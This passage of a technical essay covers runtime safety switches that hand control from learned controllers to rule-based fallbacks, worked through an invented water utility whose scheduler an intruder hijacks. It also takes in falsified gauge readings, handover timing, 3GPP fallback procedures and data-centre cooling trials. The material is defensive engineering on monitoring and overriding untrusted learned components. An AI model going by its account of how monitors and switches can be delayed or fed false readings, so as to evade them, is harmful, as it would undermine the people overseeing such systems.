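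The switch should check whether the plant's next condition is recoverable, rather than just look further ahead. Miller and colleagues note that however far ahead the switch looks, a failure can already be unavoidable but still too distant to detect. They define a recoverable set as one that contains no unsafe conditions and that the plant never leaves while the fallback is in control. If the switch only lets the learned component move the plant within this set, the plant stays safe indefinitely.

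Under this definition, whether the tank is recoverable depends on how soon a pump can deliver water as well as on the water level. A tank at 25% is recoverable if a pump will start delivering in one minute, but it may not be if the pump is idle and needs five.

Switching to the fallback at the edge of the recoverable set can be too cautious. In another three-condition example, the learned component could have moved the plant safely from the brink back to the start, although the fallback could not. The switching rule never lets the learned component take the plant to the brink, so the plant gets no benefit from that component.

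To reduce this loss, Miller and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the switch. They rewarded it for using the untrusted controller and gave it a very large penalty for reaching an unsafe condition. In simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader, the trained switch never let the follower get too close, while switches that looked ahead for unsafe conditions sometimes did. It also often increased the use of the untrusted controller by more than 50%. But their proof covers only a switch that has learned the best possible policy, and a clean record in simulation doesn't show that a network has learned it. A utility that used a trained switch would also be putting a learned component into the part of the system that is supposed to be simple enough to check.

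### How low the scheduler may let the tank run

The invented utility can find its limit with a short calculation. Suppose that the tank falls by at most 2 percentage points a minute, which might happen if a water main burst during a large fire. The fallback needs 5 minutes to restore the flow, after which the tank stops falling. The alarm and the handover take another 3 minutes. The scheduler may then run the pumps only while the tank is above

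20 + 2 × (5 + 3) = 36%.

If trouble starts at 36%, the tank is at 30% when the fallback takes over and at 20% when the water starts flowing again. So 30% is the edge of the recoverable set when the pumps are idle. The 6 points above it allow for the time before the fallback takes over.

A level-gauge alarm set at 30%, as in the earlier voting example, would come too late in the worst case, because the tank could fall to 14%. The old rule passes the test because it starts a pump at 40%, and five minutes at the fastest rate of fall would take the tank to 30%.

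The utility cannot enforce the limit just by raising the scheduler's target, since the intruder changed that setting. The switch should read its own gauge and revert to the rule at 36%, whether or not an alarm has sounded. On the night of the intrusion, this would have kept the city supplied even if the security monitor had detected nothing. But the intruder would have controlled the pumps for longer, so the utility still needs the monitor.

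The figures must allow for the worst commands anyone could send through the scheduler, as well as its normal behaviour. Suppose an intruder started and stopped the pumps so often that the motors overheated and their protection locked them out for 10 minutes. The fallback would then need 15 minutes to restore the flow instead of 5, and the limit would rise to 20 + 2 × (15 + 3) = 56%. The utility could avoid this with a trusted device that limits the number of starts.

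A higher limit costs money because the scheduler saves by letting the tank run down while electricity is expensive. Each minute of delay raises the limit by 2 percentage points, so cutting the alarm and handover time from 3 minutes to 1 would lower the limit to 32%.

### How often the switch has to check

The calculation treats the 3 minutes as given, but part of any delay comes from the switch itself, which checks the plant only at intervals. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, builds the interval into the switching rule. If the switch checks once every Δ seconds, it must hand over to the fallback whenever the plant could leave the safe set within 2Δ seconds under the worst possible commands.

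The factor of two covers the wait until the switch's next check and the wait until the fallback acts, each at most Δ. Suppose the switch finds that the plant will stay safe for 2Δ and leaves the learned component in control. At the next check, at least Δ remains. If the switch then hands over, the fallback will act before that time runs out, because it also runs at least once every Δ.

SOTER requires a safe set that the plant never leaves once the fallback is in control. For the tank, this is the recoverable set, whose edge is at 30% when the pumps are idle, instead of everything above 20%. If the switch checked every 90 seconds, 2Δ would be 3 minutes and the limit would again be 36%. If it checked every five minutes, as often as the scheduler sets the pump speeds, the limit would be 30 + 2 × 10 = 50%. Frequent checks let the learned component stay in control at lower tank levels, but Desai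 and colleagues warn that they can also make control switch between it and the fallback more often.

One of their own examples, a drone's battery, resembles the tank. They add the charge the drone needs to land from its greatest height to the most it could use in 2Δ. If the battery falls below that total, a certified planner lands the drone. The ordinary planner gets control back only when the charge is above 85%.

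They also tested the rule on a drone moving between four points. The untrusted controller took 10 seconds on its own but could hit obstacles, and the safe controller took 24 seconds. With switching, the journey took 14 seconds.

In a longer test, a simulated drone patrolled a city for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 kilometres. The untrusted components were in control more than 96% of the time. Safe controllers took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the switch made the right decision, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough. The proof assumes that the controller runs on time, which the computer's operating system did not guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes. The 36% limit also assumes that the handover happens on time, and it would be wrong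 if the handover sometimes took 10 minutes.

### Three ways to make sure that the fallback can cope

Classic Simplex and SOTER both need a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance. For the tank, one line of arithmetic proves this. When a plant's behaviour is *linear*, meaning that its responses add up in proportion to the causes, and its limits are linear too, a standard calculation can produce both the fallback and the switching rule. Mehmood and colleagues note that no direct method exists when either the behaviour or the limits are nonlinear, and that this has kept engineers from using Simplex more widely.

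Their alternative, Black-Box Simplex, does not need the advance proof. At each step, the learned component proposes one command, and an unverified backup controller adds further commands to make a complete recovery plan. The switch checks the whole plan, usually by simulating it. If the plan would keep the plant safe indefinitely, the switch carries out the plan's first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the switch continues with the plan it stored at the previous step.

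Suppose the example tank is at 48% and the scheduler proposes to leave the pumps off for five minutes. The backup controller adds an instruction to start them after that. In the worst case, the tank falls to 38% while the pumps are off and to 28% while they start, so the switch accepts the plan. Five minutes later, the tank has fallen to 38%, and the scheduler again proposes to leave the pumps off. This time the tank could fall to 18%, so the switch rejects the plan and follows the stored one, which starts the pumps. An external alarm could also trigger the stored plan, since the switch always has one ready.

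The plan must end in behavior that can continue indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could stop at the side of the road, and that a group of aircraft could fly in non-crossing circles until a person intervenes. Miller and colleagues list Black-Box Simplex as safe only if every safe condition is also recoverable. Mehmood and colleagues' proof doesn't require that assumption, because the switch accepts only plans that stay safe indefinitely, but it requires a safe plan at the start.

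In one of their simulations, 12 robots crossed a circle at the same time. The switch rejected the proposed plan 10 times, and all the robots arrived without colliding. They also simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another, with neural networks giving the collision-avoidance instructions. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other when only the networks were used. With Black-Box Simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the three aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone led to a collision, whereas Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

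Black-Box Simplex interferes less than one might expect. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe, but they sent the aircraft on long detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft come within 1,600 feet of each other and stay closer to their direct routes.

The checks could be too slow in practice. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. A slow check would leave the aircraft following old plans, though it would not make them unsafe. The checks also assume that the model of the plant is accurate.

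In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) build the requirement into normal operation. They consider machines that rely on a learned vision system, such as a delivery drone. When the vision fails, the drone can no longer locate obstacles, so landing at once might put it on a busy road.

Their controller uses *model predictive control*, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At each step, it makes two plans, one for the task and one for an emergency. The emergency plan may use only measurements that remain reliable without the vision system, and it must end in a region where the machine can stay safe without vision. Both plans begin with the same command, so if a monitor reports at the next step that the vision system has failed, the controller can follow the rest of the emergency plan. Unlike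 Black-Box Simplex, this method depends on an alarm, because the controller may act on false information until the monitor reports the failure.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where it was not allowed to land. It kept an emergency landing available on the near side, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a plan that could reach the far side. A controller that looked for an emergency plan only after the drone's vision failed came down in the forbidden strip.

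Sinha and colleagues also simulated an aircraft steering along a runway by camera. They had trained its vision system on clear mornings, and it failed in rain or snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They used 100 runs to set the monitor's threshold and 900 to test it. With the threshold set for a risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which it braked, it would otherwise have left the runway. The 10% figure holds only if the aircraft meets the same mix of conditions in service as in the 100 runs. The method doesn't cover returning to normal control after a fault.

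| | Fallback proved in advance | Black-Box Simplex | Fallback-safe predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the invented utility would do | Never let the scheduler run the pumps below 36% | Accept each pump command only with a recovery plan that passes a simulation | Plan the pumping and a recovery together every five minutes |
| What has to be correct | The proof, the switch and the model of the plant | The switch and the model of the plant | The model of the plant, the remaining measurements and the alarm |
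| Main difficulty | Proofs are hard for complicated plants | The simulation has to finish in time | A missed alarm removes the guarantee |

The invented utility should choose the fixed limit, because it is easy to calculate and an operator can check it against a gauge. The other methods make more sense for aircraft and drones, where no single number separates recoverable conditions from unrecoverable ones.

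### When an intrusion report comes soon enough

An accurate intrusion report can still arrive too late. In *Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems*, Carvalho, Wu and colleagues (2018) worked out exactly when it arrives in time. They describe a plant as a set of conditions linked by events. A supervisor can block some events, such as the opening of a valve, but not others, such as a rise in demand. In the main version of the problem, an attacker allows events that the supervisor has blocked. Once a detector establishes that an attack has taken place, the supervisor enters a safe mode, in which it blocks every event it can.

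They prove that this protects the plant if and only if, on every route from an attack to damage, the detector detects the attack with certainty before the damage occurs and the rest of the route still includes an event that the supervisor can block. Testing the plant against an attacker who strikes at every opportunity is enough, because a plant that passes is also safe from less persistent attackers.

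In their small example, the attacker enables a forbidden event, and the detector recognises the attack immediately, before any damage. But the supervisor cannot block the one event left before the unsafe condition, so the plant can still reach that condition. The invented utility would be in the same position if its security monitor identified an intruder when the tank was at 25%. The alarm would be correct, but the city's demand could use up the remaining 5 points in two and a half minutes, before the pumps could respond.

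The result needs two changes to fit the utility. Blocking everything would stop the pumps, so the utility must instead check whether the fallback can still prevent the damage. Carvalho and colleagues also wait for certainty, but the utility can revert on suspicion and keep more of its margin.

### When the switch receives false readings

All these methods work only if the switch receives accurate readings of the plant's condition. If an attacker can make the gauge show 50% when the tank is at 25%, a switch that follows the 36% rule will do nothing. Authentication doesn't help if the attacker controls the gauge itself.

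Al-Eryani works out how many trustworthy measurements the switch needs, using learned controllers in mobile phone networks as the example. Suppose an attacker may have corrupted up to *q* measurement channels and nobody knows which. The switch can rely on its readings only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined after removing any 2*q* channels.

The invented tank's three gauges meet this condition for one corrupted gauge, because any one gauge still gives the level if the other two are removed. The switch takes the middle reading. If the gauges show 34%, 34% and 70%, the middle reading is 34% and the switch reverts to the rule. This is two-out-of-three voting again, so one false gauge can neither hide a low level nor cause a needless reversion.

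Two gauges do not meet the condition. If they show 34% and 70%, one of them is wrong, but the switch cannot determine which. Acting on the lower reading would protect the city's water supply, but an attacker who controlled one gauge could then force a reversion at any time by making it show a low level. Al-Eryani proves this in general. If a switch reverts whenever any plausible condition is too close to danger, the plant stays safe even with too few good measurements, but the learned component may have to stay off. The extra gauges therefore let the utility keep using the scheduler.

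The condition applies only to the quantity that matters for safety. The invented utility needs the level of the tank, but not the flow in every pipe. Al-Eryani modeled a network with eight measurement channels and six cells, each the area that one base station serves. The switch could tolerate one corrupted channel if it needed the load on every cell, two if it needed the load on only one cell, and three if it needed only the total load. Al-Eryani tried the total-load version on 32 networks, and it helped in 78% of them but in none of those arranged as a one-way chain.

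Some measurements are much harder to corrupt than others. In a mobile network, an attacker who owns phones can influence phone reports but cannot write to the counters inside a base station. The six-cell model has six channels based on phone reports. Adding two trusted counters let the switch tolerate one corrupted phone channel, and adding three let it tolerate all six, because three counters were enough to work out the network's condition without phone reports. If an attacker could corrupt the counters too, adding three raised the limit to only two corrupted channels.

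The counters' positions also mattered. Two counters in neighbouring cells tolerated two corrupted channels, while two on opposite sides of the network tolerated one. Al-Eryani warns that other networks may give the opposite result, so engineers have to calculate the best positions for each network.

These results assume perfect measurements, but real gauges have small errors. If each honest gauge on the tank is accurate to within 1 point, a reading of 37% could mean a true level of 36%, so the switch should revert when the middle reading falls below 37%. The scheduler would then have to keep the true level above 38% to avoid needless reversions. Al-Eryani derives a similar margin for networks and shows that if the errors are too large, the learned controller can hardly run.

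An attacker can also change the plant instead of the readings, for example by opening fire hydrants until the tank actually falls to 36%. The gauges would then be correct, and the switch would revert as it should. Al-Eryani notes that no monitor can stop an attacker with this much influence over the plant from forcing a reversion.

The invented utility could get most of the benefit of a trusted counter from a float switch, which opens or closes a contact as the water passes a set level. An engineer would mount it slightly above the 36% mark and wire it directly to the pump controls. An intruder on the network could not alter it, so the plant would still fall back to the rules in time even if every networked gauge gave a false reading. But a float can stick, so the utility would have to test it regularly.

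## Handing over control in time and without a jolt

The 36% limit assumes that the invented utility can raise the alarm and put the fallback in charge of the pumps within 3 minutes. If the steps happen in the wrong order, the handover can take longer, or two controllers can end up commanding the same pump.

### The order of the steps

Suppose the pump controller, a small computer beside the pumps, stores the scheduler's planned speeds for the next hour in case the network fails. The handover then has seven steps.

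| Step | What the switch does | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Checks that the alarm is genuine and new, then latches it | The alarm clears halfway and leaves the handover unfinished |
| Block | Stops passing on the scheduler's commands | Two controllers command one pump |
| Cancel | Removes the scheduler's stored commands from the pump controller and keeps a copy | An old stop command shuts off a pump that the fallback has started |
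| Update | Gives the fallback the tank level, the pump speeds and the recent starts | The fallback restarts an overheated pump, whose protection locks it out for 10 minutes |
| Start | Connects the fallback's commands to the pumps | The pumps have no controller |
| Confirm | Checks that the fallback's commands reach the pumps | The tank drains while the control room's screens show a normal handover |
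| Record | Stores the alarm, the times and the last commands from each controller | Staff cannot establish what controlled the pumps at a given minute |

Starting the fallback before blocking the scheduler could do the most damage. Suppose the tank is at 39%. The fallback starts a pump, the scheduler's next command stops it within five minutes, and the fallback starts it again. A pump needs five minutes to deliver water, so the tank could keep falling even though the pump starts a dozen times an hour. All those starts could also overheat the motor.

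The utility should block the scheduler's commands at the switch, because a faulty or hijacked scheduler might not respond to an instruction to stop. The switch must block new commands before it cancels earlier ones. Otherwise the scheduler could send more to the pump controller just after the old ones were cleared.

Blocking first leaves a short time with no controller. The pumps keep their last speeds, and even in the worst case the tank loses only 2 percentage points in a minute. A drone cannot wait that long. Its fallback has to run constantly in the background with fresh measurements, so that the switch can replace one controller's command with the other's almost instantly.

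Confirmation should come from the equipment, because the fallback's program can report that it is running even when its commands don't reach the motor. Usually a flow meter or the motor's measured speed is enough. But on the night of the intrusion, the pumps were off and the rule left them off, so there was no change to measure. Then the pump controller could report the source of its current command, or the fallback could run a pump for a few minutes as a test. If no confirmation arrives in time, the switch should call an operator and keep the scheduler blocked, while the float switch can still start a pump.

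### Where the time goes

Kumar divides this kind of response into observation, decision, command and actuation. For the invented utility, the corresponding delays might look like this when the tank is falling at 2 points a minute:

| Part of the delay | What takes the time | Longest time | Fall in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The switch reads its gauge every 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 3 points |
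| Decision | The switch takes a second reading to rule out a glitch | 15 seconds | 0.5 points |
| Transmission | The order travels to the pump controller | 15 seconds | 0.5 points |
| Execution | The switch blocks the scheduler and connects the fallback | 60 seconds | 2 points |
| Pump start | Water begins to reach the tank | 5 minutes | 10 points |

The first four rows add up to the 3-minute allowance, and all five account for the 16 percentage points between 36% and 20%. The security monitor took 4 minutes to detect the intruder, longer than the allowance, but this did no harm because the tank was at 62%. The allowance applies to the switch's own gauge, which protects the tank when the level is close to the limit.

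Reading the gauge every 30 seconds would save 2 points, while removing the decision and transmission delays would save only 1, so a faster network would not be worth buying for this utility. Kumar warns that more frequent monitoring adds traffic and that a tighter threshold raises more false alarms. Giving some messages priority doesn't guarantee the total time. The utility should set a time limit for the whole chain and test it from end to end, since each part could look fast enough while the total was too long.

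### How quickly a correction loses its value

Kumar tested the effect of such delays by simulating one cell of a mobile network, reduced to two changing quantities and a single control action. The simulation started with a trusted learned policy, then changed the conditions in the cell and activated a new learned policy at the same moment. Kumar trained 150 new policies of widely varying quality and ran each with 20 different sequences of random noise.

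The experiment compared three ways of introducing the new policy:

- **Immediate full change:** the new policy took over completely, and nothing corrected it afterwards.
- **Threshold rollback:** the system returned to the trusted policy when a performance measure crossed a threshold.
- **Gradual blending:** the system mixed the two policies' commands and reduced the new policy's share when the cell moved further from its normal state.

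Kumar then delayed only the corrections, by 0 to 40 simulation steps. The immediate full change had no corrections, so its result was the same at every delay.

The main measure was the total shortfall in service after the change. With no added delay, it averaged 47.02 for the immediate full change with no correction, 20.53 for threshold rollback and 7.57 for gradual blending. With a five-step delay, the shortfall rose to 46.29 for rollback, which lost about 97% of its benefit, and to 34.97 for blending, which lost about 69%. Blending's shortfall reached 41.26 at ten steps and 44.38 at 40, only 5.6% lower than with no correction.

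On a second measure, which covered the period after the cell had settled, the immediate full change scored 1.004, while blending rose from 0.250 with no delay to 0.946 with a delay of five steps. From eight steps onwards, Kumar detected no difference between the two. The benefit blending kept at longer delays therefore seems to have come early in the transition.

These numbers do not show how fast a real system has to be, because the simulation is simplified and its steps do not correspond to milliseconds. The simulation also tests a move to a new learned policy and back to an older one, without any written rules. The immediate full change did poorly, but it put an untested policy in control, so its result is no argument against cutting off a learned component at once. The experiment does show that a correction can lose almost all its value before anyone would call it slow, and that the rate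 of loss depends on the kind of correction.

### Starting from the current output

Even a fast handover can cause damage if the fallback's first command differs greatly from the learned component's last one. Engineers prevent this with *bumpless transfer*, in which the standby controller continually adjusts itself to match the live output.

Suppose the invented utility also has a booster pump that supplies a few streets above the tank. A learned controller sets its speed. The fallback is a conventional controller that aims for a pressure of 4.0 bar using two terms:

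speed = 10 × *e* + *I*.

Here *e* is the pressure shortfall in bar, and *I* is a running total that grows by 2 × *e* every second. The running total lets the fallback correct a small shortfall that persists.

To save electricity, the learned controller runs the pump at 70% of full speed, which keeps the pressure at 3.9 bar. The shortfall is 0.1 bar, so the first term is 1. Suppose *I* starts at 69, so that the fallback's output is also 70%. Because the fallback isn't connected to the pump, it cannot remove the shortfall, and *I* keeps growing by 0.2 a second. Engineers call this build-up *windup*. After two and a half minutes, the fallback's output reaches 100%. Switching to it then would make the pump jump from 70% to 100%, and the surge in pressure could burst an old pipe.

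With bumpless transfer, the fallback resets *I* every second to the live speed minus the first term, which here is 70 − 1 = 69. The fallback's first command is therefore 70% whenever the handover happens. One second later the command is about 70.2%, and the speed then rises gently until the pressure reaches 4.0 bar.

The tank's 40% and 80% rule needs something simpler: it has to start with the pump's actual state, because it leaves the pump as it is between those levels. If the tank were at 45% and a running pump were wrongly recorded as off, the rule would stop the pump and then have to start it again at 40%.

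Matching the last output is less attractive after misuse, because the intruder may have chosen it. If the booster pump is at 20% when the alarm sounds, the fallback should still start from 20%, since a sudden jump could damage the pipes. But it should then raise the speed as fast as is safe for the pipes, towards a value engineers chose in advance. At 5 percentage points a second, it would reach 70% in 10 seconds.

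### Blending or cutting

A utility could also hand over by blending, reducing the scheduler's share of each command from 100% to zero over several minutes. Blending is gentle on the equipment and leaves time to stop if the fallback performs badly. It makes sense when both controllers are basically sound and there is plenty of time. For example, if new housing had made the scheduler's forecasts somewhat worse and the tank was 70% full, the utility could take an hour without harm.

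A mixture of two reasonable commands can be worse than either. If one controller steers a car to the left of an obstacle and the other steers it to the right, the average steers it straight at the obstacle. Similarly, a pump cannot push water uphill below some minimum speed, so the average of "off" and a working speed may be too slow to move any water.

Suppose this speed is 60%, the scheduler has set the pump to off and the fallback sets it to full speed. During a 10-minute blend, the pump would deliver nothing for the first 6 minutes. If the tank was at 30% when the blend began, and the usual five-minute wait started only once the pump reached 60%, the level could fall to 8%, compared with 20% without the blend. The utility would have to raise the 36% limit to 48% to allow for the blend.

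Misuse usually calls for an immediate cut, because a gradual handover would leave the intruder some control of the pump through the scheduler. Halfway through a blend, if the fallback asked for 70% and the intruder sent zero, the pump would run at 35% and deliver no water. The same applies when the cause is unknown, since it may be misuse.

The switch can cut off the scheduler immediately without jolting the equipment if the fallback then changes the pump's speed gradually. This gives the utility most of the smoothness of blending without leaving the intruder any control.

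### Fallback in mobile networks

Mobile networks have standard commands for handing control between a learned model and its fallback. The standards organisation 3GPP defines them in specifications that it publishes in numbered releases. The learned models can predict which radio beam will suit a phone best, or how the radio channel between phone and base station will soon change. The fallback is conventional measurement and reporting.

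A Release 18 study defined the basic terms, and 3GPP (2025) repeats the definitions in a draft report on how consistently its groups use AI vocabulary. *Activation* enables a model for a particular feature, and *deactivation* disables it. *Switching* deactivates one model and activates another for the same feature. *Fallback* is a return to operation without AI.

Switching would be a weak response to misuse because it leaves a learned component in control. If an attacker were falsifying a model's measurements, the replacement might receive the same false data.

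Release 19 turned part of the study into specifications for models that run entirely on the phone or entirely in the network. Under 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the base station starts the monitoring of a phone's AI function and decides how to respond to the results. Ericsson's *Solving standardization challenges in AI driven networks* explains that the base station turns a feature on and off, but the phone chooses which of its own models to use for it.

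When an active function no longer suits the conditions, 3GPP has the phone report the change rather than deactivate the function itself. The base station should then deactivate the function or remove its configuration. But for reports that the phone sends at regular intervals, the phone activates a suitable function by itself once it has told the base station that the function applies. The invented utility does the opposite, letting any pumping station fall back alone but not reinstate the scheduler alone.

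There may be good reasons for the difference. If a phone stopped predicting without telling the base station, the base station might treat an ordinary measurement as a forecast. A late fallback also usually slows a phone user's data somewhat, whereas it could leave a city without water. Still, Kumar wants every device to be able to fall back by itself when communication fails, which would mean changing this procedure for AI functions on phones.

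Other AI functions help the network itself save energy, balance load and move phones between cells. ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), the European edition of a 3GPP specification, recommends that operators be able to activate and deactivate these functions directly or through a policy they set in advance. If a model performs badly, the operator can return to an earlier model or run the network without machine learning, in either case without interrupting service. The specification also recommends keeping a history of each model's outputs and the conditions at the time, which would help with the last step of the handover.

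#### The missing time limit

Kumar mainly criticizes the plans for Releases 19 and 20 for including switching and fallback without limiting the total time they may take. The detailed documents support this, as the Release 19 procedure for unsuitable functions gives the base station no deadline.

3GPP's *Processing delay requirements for RRC procedures*, from Release 17, gives a phone 10 milliseconds to process an ordinary change of configuration. This limit applies from when the phone has received the whole message ordering the change, so it excludes the time taken by detection, decision and transmission.

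Detection could easily take much longer than that. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (Huang, Wen and Li, 2025) gives 40 to 160 milliseconds as the usual interval between reports on the radio channel. If a base station waited for five bad results in a row, with one result per report, detection would take roughly 200 to 800 milliseconds.

In late 2025, 3GPP's performance group agreed not to limit the activation delay for beam prediction, or the delay in reporting how well the predictions are working (*AI/ML ad-hoc meeting minutes*, 2025). Nokia argued that the existing timing rules would be enough because these results are sent in an ordinary channel report. Qualcomm disagreed because those rules do not account for clashes between different radio signals.

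3GPP's *Topic Summary for R19 AI for air interface* (2025) records similar agreements for predictions of the radio channel, although 3GPP noted for an earlier meeting that Samsung had proposed activation limits for some kinds of report. All these decisions concern activation and monitoring, so they do not rule out a limit on fallback, but they leave the network with few time limits on which to base one.

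The same summary describes a useful way to decide when to fall back. The phone calculates two scores, one for how well the prediction matched the actual channel and one for how well the last ordinary measurement would have matched it. The second score shows roughly how well the fallback would have done, so the base station can compare the learned component with it. Qualcomm warned that the ratio of the two scores can look good when both are poor, so the base station should also check the first score by itself.

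#### When both ends have to change

Release 20 adds two-part models, which compress a report on the phone and decompress it in the network. 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026) lists performance monitoring and a procedure for pairing the two parts among the aims of this work.

A slow handover here, like a forged order, can leave the two ends mismatched for a time. Kumar notes that faster commands shorten this period but don't help when a command reaches only one end. Acknowledgements can't fully solve the problem either, because the last one can always get lost. Kumar therefore suggests that both ends use a shared identifier for the intended pair and an agreed time for the change, and that they enter a known recovery state if confirmation doesn't arrive by a deadline.

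To make the switch faster, Kumar points to a method that mobile networks already use to move a phone between cells. The base station sends the phone the settings for several possible cells in advance, so a short command only has to name one of them. A fallback command could work the same way, although Kumar would add one only if measurements showed that the ordinary route was too slow. The invented utility already stores its 40% and 80% limits at the pumps, so the alarm only has to select them.

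There is still time to add a limit for 6G. Jain and Chen (2026), in *3GPP Release 20*, expect the first 6G specifications in Release 21, whose detailed protocols would be finished in December 2028 under the dates proposed in their slides. The same stage of Release 20 is due much sooner, in March 2027.

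## The rule-based fallback and why it may fail when called

A fast handover doesn't help if the fallback cannot run the plant. The invented utility's 40% and 80% rule controlled the pumps every day until the scheduler took over. Since then the rule may have gone unused for years while staff replaced gauges, pumps and cables, so nobody can be sure it still works.

### What a fallback needs

The rule needs a level reading, a computer to run on, electricity and a pump. If it shares any of these with the scheduler, one fault can stop both. The utility should buy a second gauge and a small separate controller, which are cheap, but a second set of pumps is expensive, so the rule and the scheduler will probably have to share pumps. In a power cut, neither can run an electric pump, and the city depends on a generator or the water already in the tank.

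A computer shared by the AI component and its fallback is easy to overlook. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system in which one small computer per building runs all the learned parts. The system also has a set of rules as a verified fallback. Any fallback that ran only on that computer would stop whenever the computer did. The hotel's ordinary building management system, which can move the same valves with a conventional control loop, should keep working.

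The fallback also needs enough capacity for the worst moment, because it may have to take over then. The 36% limit assumes that the tank's level stops falling once water starts to arrive, even if the city is draining it by 2 percentage points a minute. If one pump adds only 1.5 points a minute, the level will keep falling by half a point a minute, from 20% to 5% in half an hour. The rule would have to start two pumps at once, and the utility would have to keep both in working order.

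The rules must also be simple enough to check. An engineer who lists the cases that the example pump rule covers will find that it has no instruction for a gauge that has stopped reporting. The engineer might add an instruction to run the pump continuously in that case, because wasting water from an overflowing tank is better than leaving the city without any.

Finally, the fallback must not depend on the learned component. This is hard to guarantee because a dependence can develop years after the engineers have finished. Suppose the scheduler fills the tank so reliably overnight that one pump is enough, and the utility postpones repairing the second. The fallback rule hasn't changed, but the plant no longer has the pumping capacity that the rule's designers assumed. The utility should therefore check every change to the plant against both the fallback and the scheduler.

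### Levels between full service and stopping

The rule can have its own fallback. If the rule's gauge or controller also fails, the invented utility can still pump water in cruder ways.

| Level | What controls the pumps | What must still work | What the city loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | The scheduler | Everything | Nothing |
| Restricted service | The scheduler, with the tank held above 60% | Everything | Some of the savings on electricity |
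| Rules | The 40% and 80% rule | A gauge, the local controller and the pumps | All of the savings |
| Float | The float switch just above 36%, with a timer | The float, the timer and the pumps | Much of the reserve for fires |
| Manual operation | Staff at the pumping station | The pumps and enough staff | The reserve, if staff are slow or make mistakes |
| Stop | Nothing | The tank and the pipes | All water, once the tank is empty |

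The rule can work without the scheduler, and the float switch can work without the gauge or the local controller, so a fault that disables one level will often leave the next available. Manual operation needs less equipment, but it needs people, who may be asleep or busy elsewhere. The utility also has to know how long each level can last. The rule could run the pumps for months, staff might manage a few days of shifts, and the tank alone might last a few hours.

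The utility can move down more than one level at a time. After misuse, for example, it should skip restricted service and go straight to the rule.

### What cooling systems lose when they revert

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a well-known fallback of this kind at Google. An AI system in the cloud directly controlled the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within a set of safety limits. A local control system checked the settings against its own limits before applying them.

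If the AI system violated a safety constraint, the plant moved automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control to the rules at any time. Because the rules ran on site, losing the cloud connection would not by itself have disabled them.

Gamble and Gao report that cooling was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline when the AI system launched, and about 30% more efficient nine months later. If the rules would have matched that baseline, reverting to them would have raised energy use by about 14% at launch and about 43% nine months later. The gap grew because the AI system improved with more data while the rules stayed the same. A day on the rules loses only that day's savings, but staff may hesitate longer before reverting when the percentage increase in energy use is three times as large.

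Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, compared a similar system with its fallback at a university and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and the plant's written rules alternated daily. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

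The plant ran on the rules by default and accepted the learned controller's settings only after an operator flipped a switch. The plant returned to the rules if the controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or produced no settings, which could happen when constraints conflicted. The researchers and Trane, the building management company, could also disable the controller by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to turn it back on.

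The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was running near full capacity and the controller had few choices. So at these sites, reverting to the rules gave up the smallest savings when the buildings needed cooling most. Engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the buildings for AI control, so the fallback was probably better than the rules in an average plant. The fallback still sometimes broke the constraints that the researchers had set for the learned controller, partly because some of those constraints were too tight.

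The learned controller can hide a fault by correcting for it, as one of its successes shows. A chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water at 43°F. The learned controller found that it could set the chiller to 47°F and stay within the 45°F limit. Rules without this correction would overcool the water, which is wasteful but safe. If the thermometer had read 2°F too low instead, the same rules would have delivered water at 47°F, above the limit, and staff might not have noticed the fault until they reverted to the rules.

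Operators have since put more learned cooling systems into service, but published evidence remains thin. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes growing use in data centres and warns that reported savings are not always comparable. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says that learned control of production-scale data centres is still in its early stages. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues had not yet controlled a valve by November 2026. It was in shadow running on 104 units, recording its decisions without carrying them out.

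*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most substantial later trial. During 2024 the controller ran for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China. At first the operator let it control only four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the others. It later controlled six, and finally all of them. It made the cooling 14% to 21% more efficient and broke no temperature limits. Starting with a few units limits the harm a bad controller can do and keeps the conventional controllers in daily use alongside it.

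### When no simple substitute exists

A machine that depends on cameras may have no rules to fall back on. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate this with a factory robot and a car. The robot can avoid hitting people by comparing its braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest object. A car with the same laser could not tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and if it stopped for every object, it would spend much of its time standing still.

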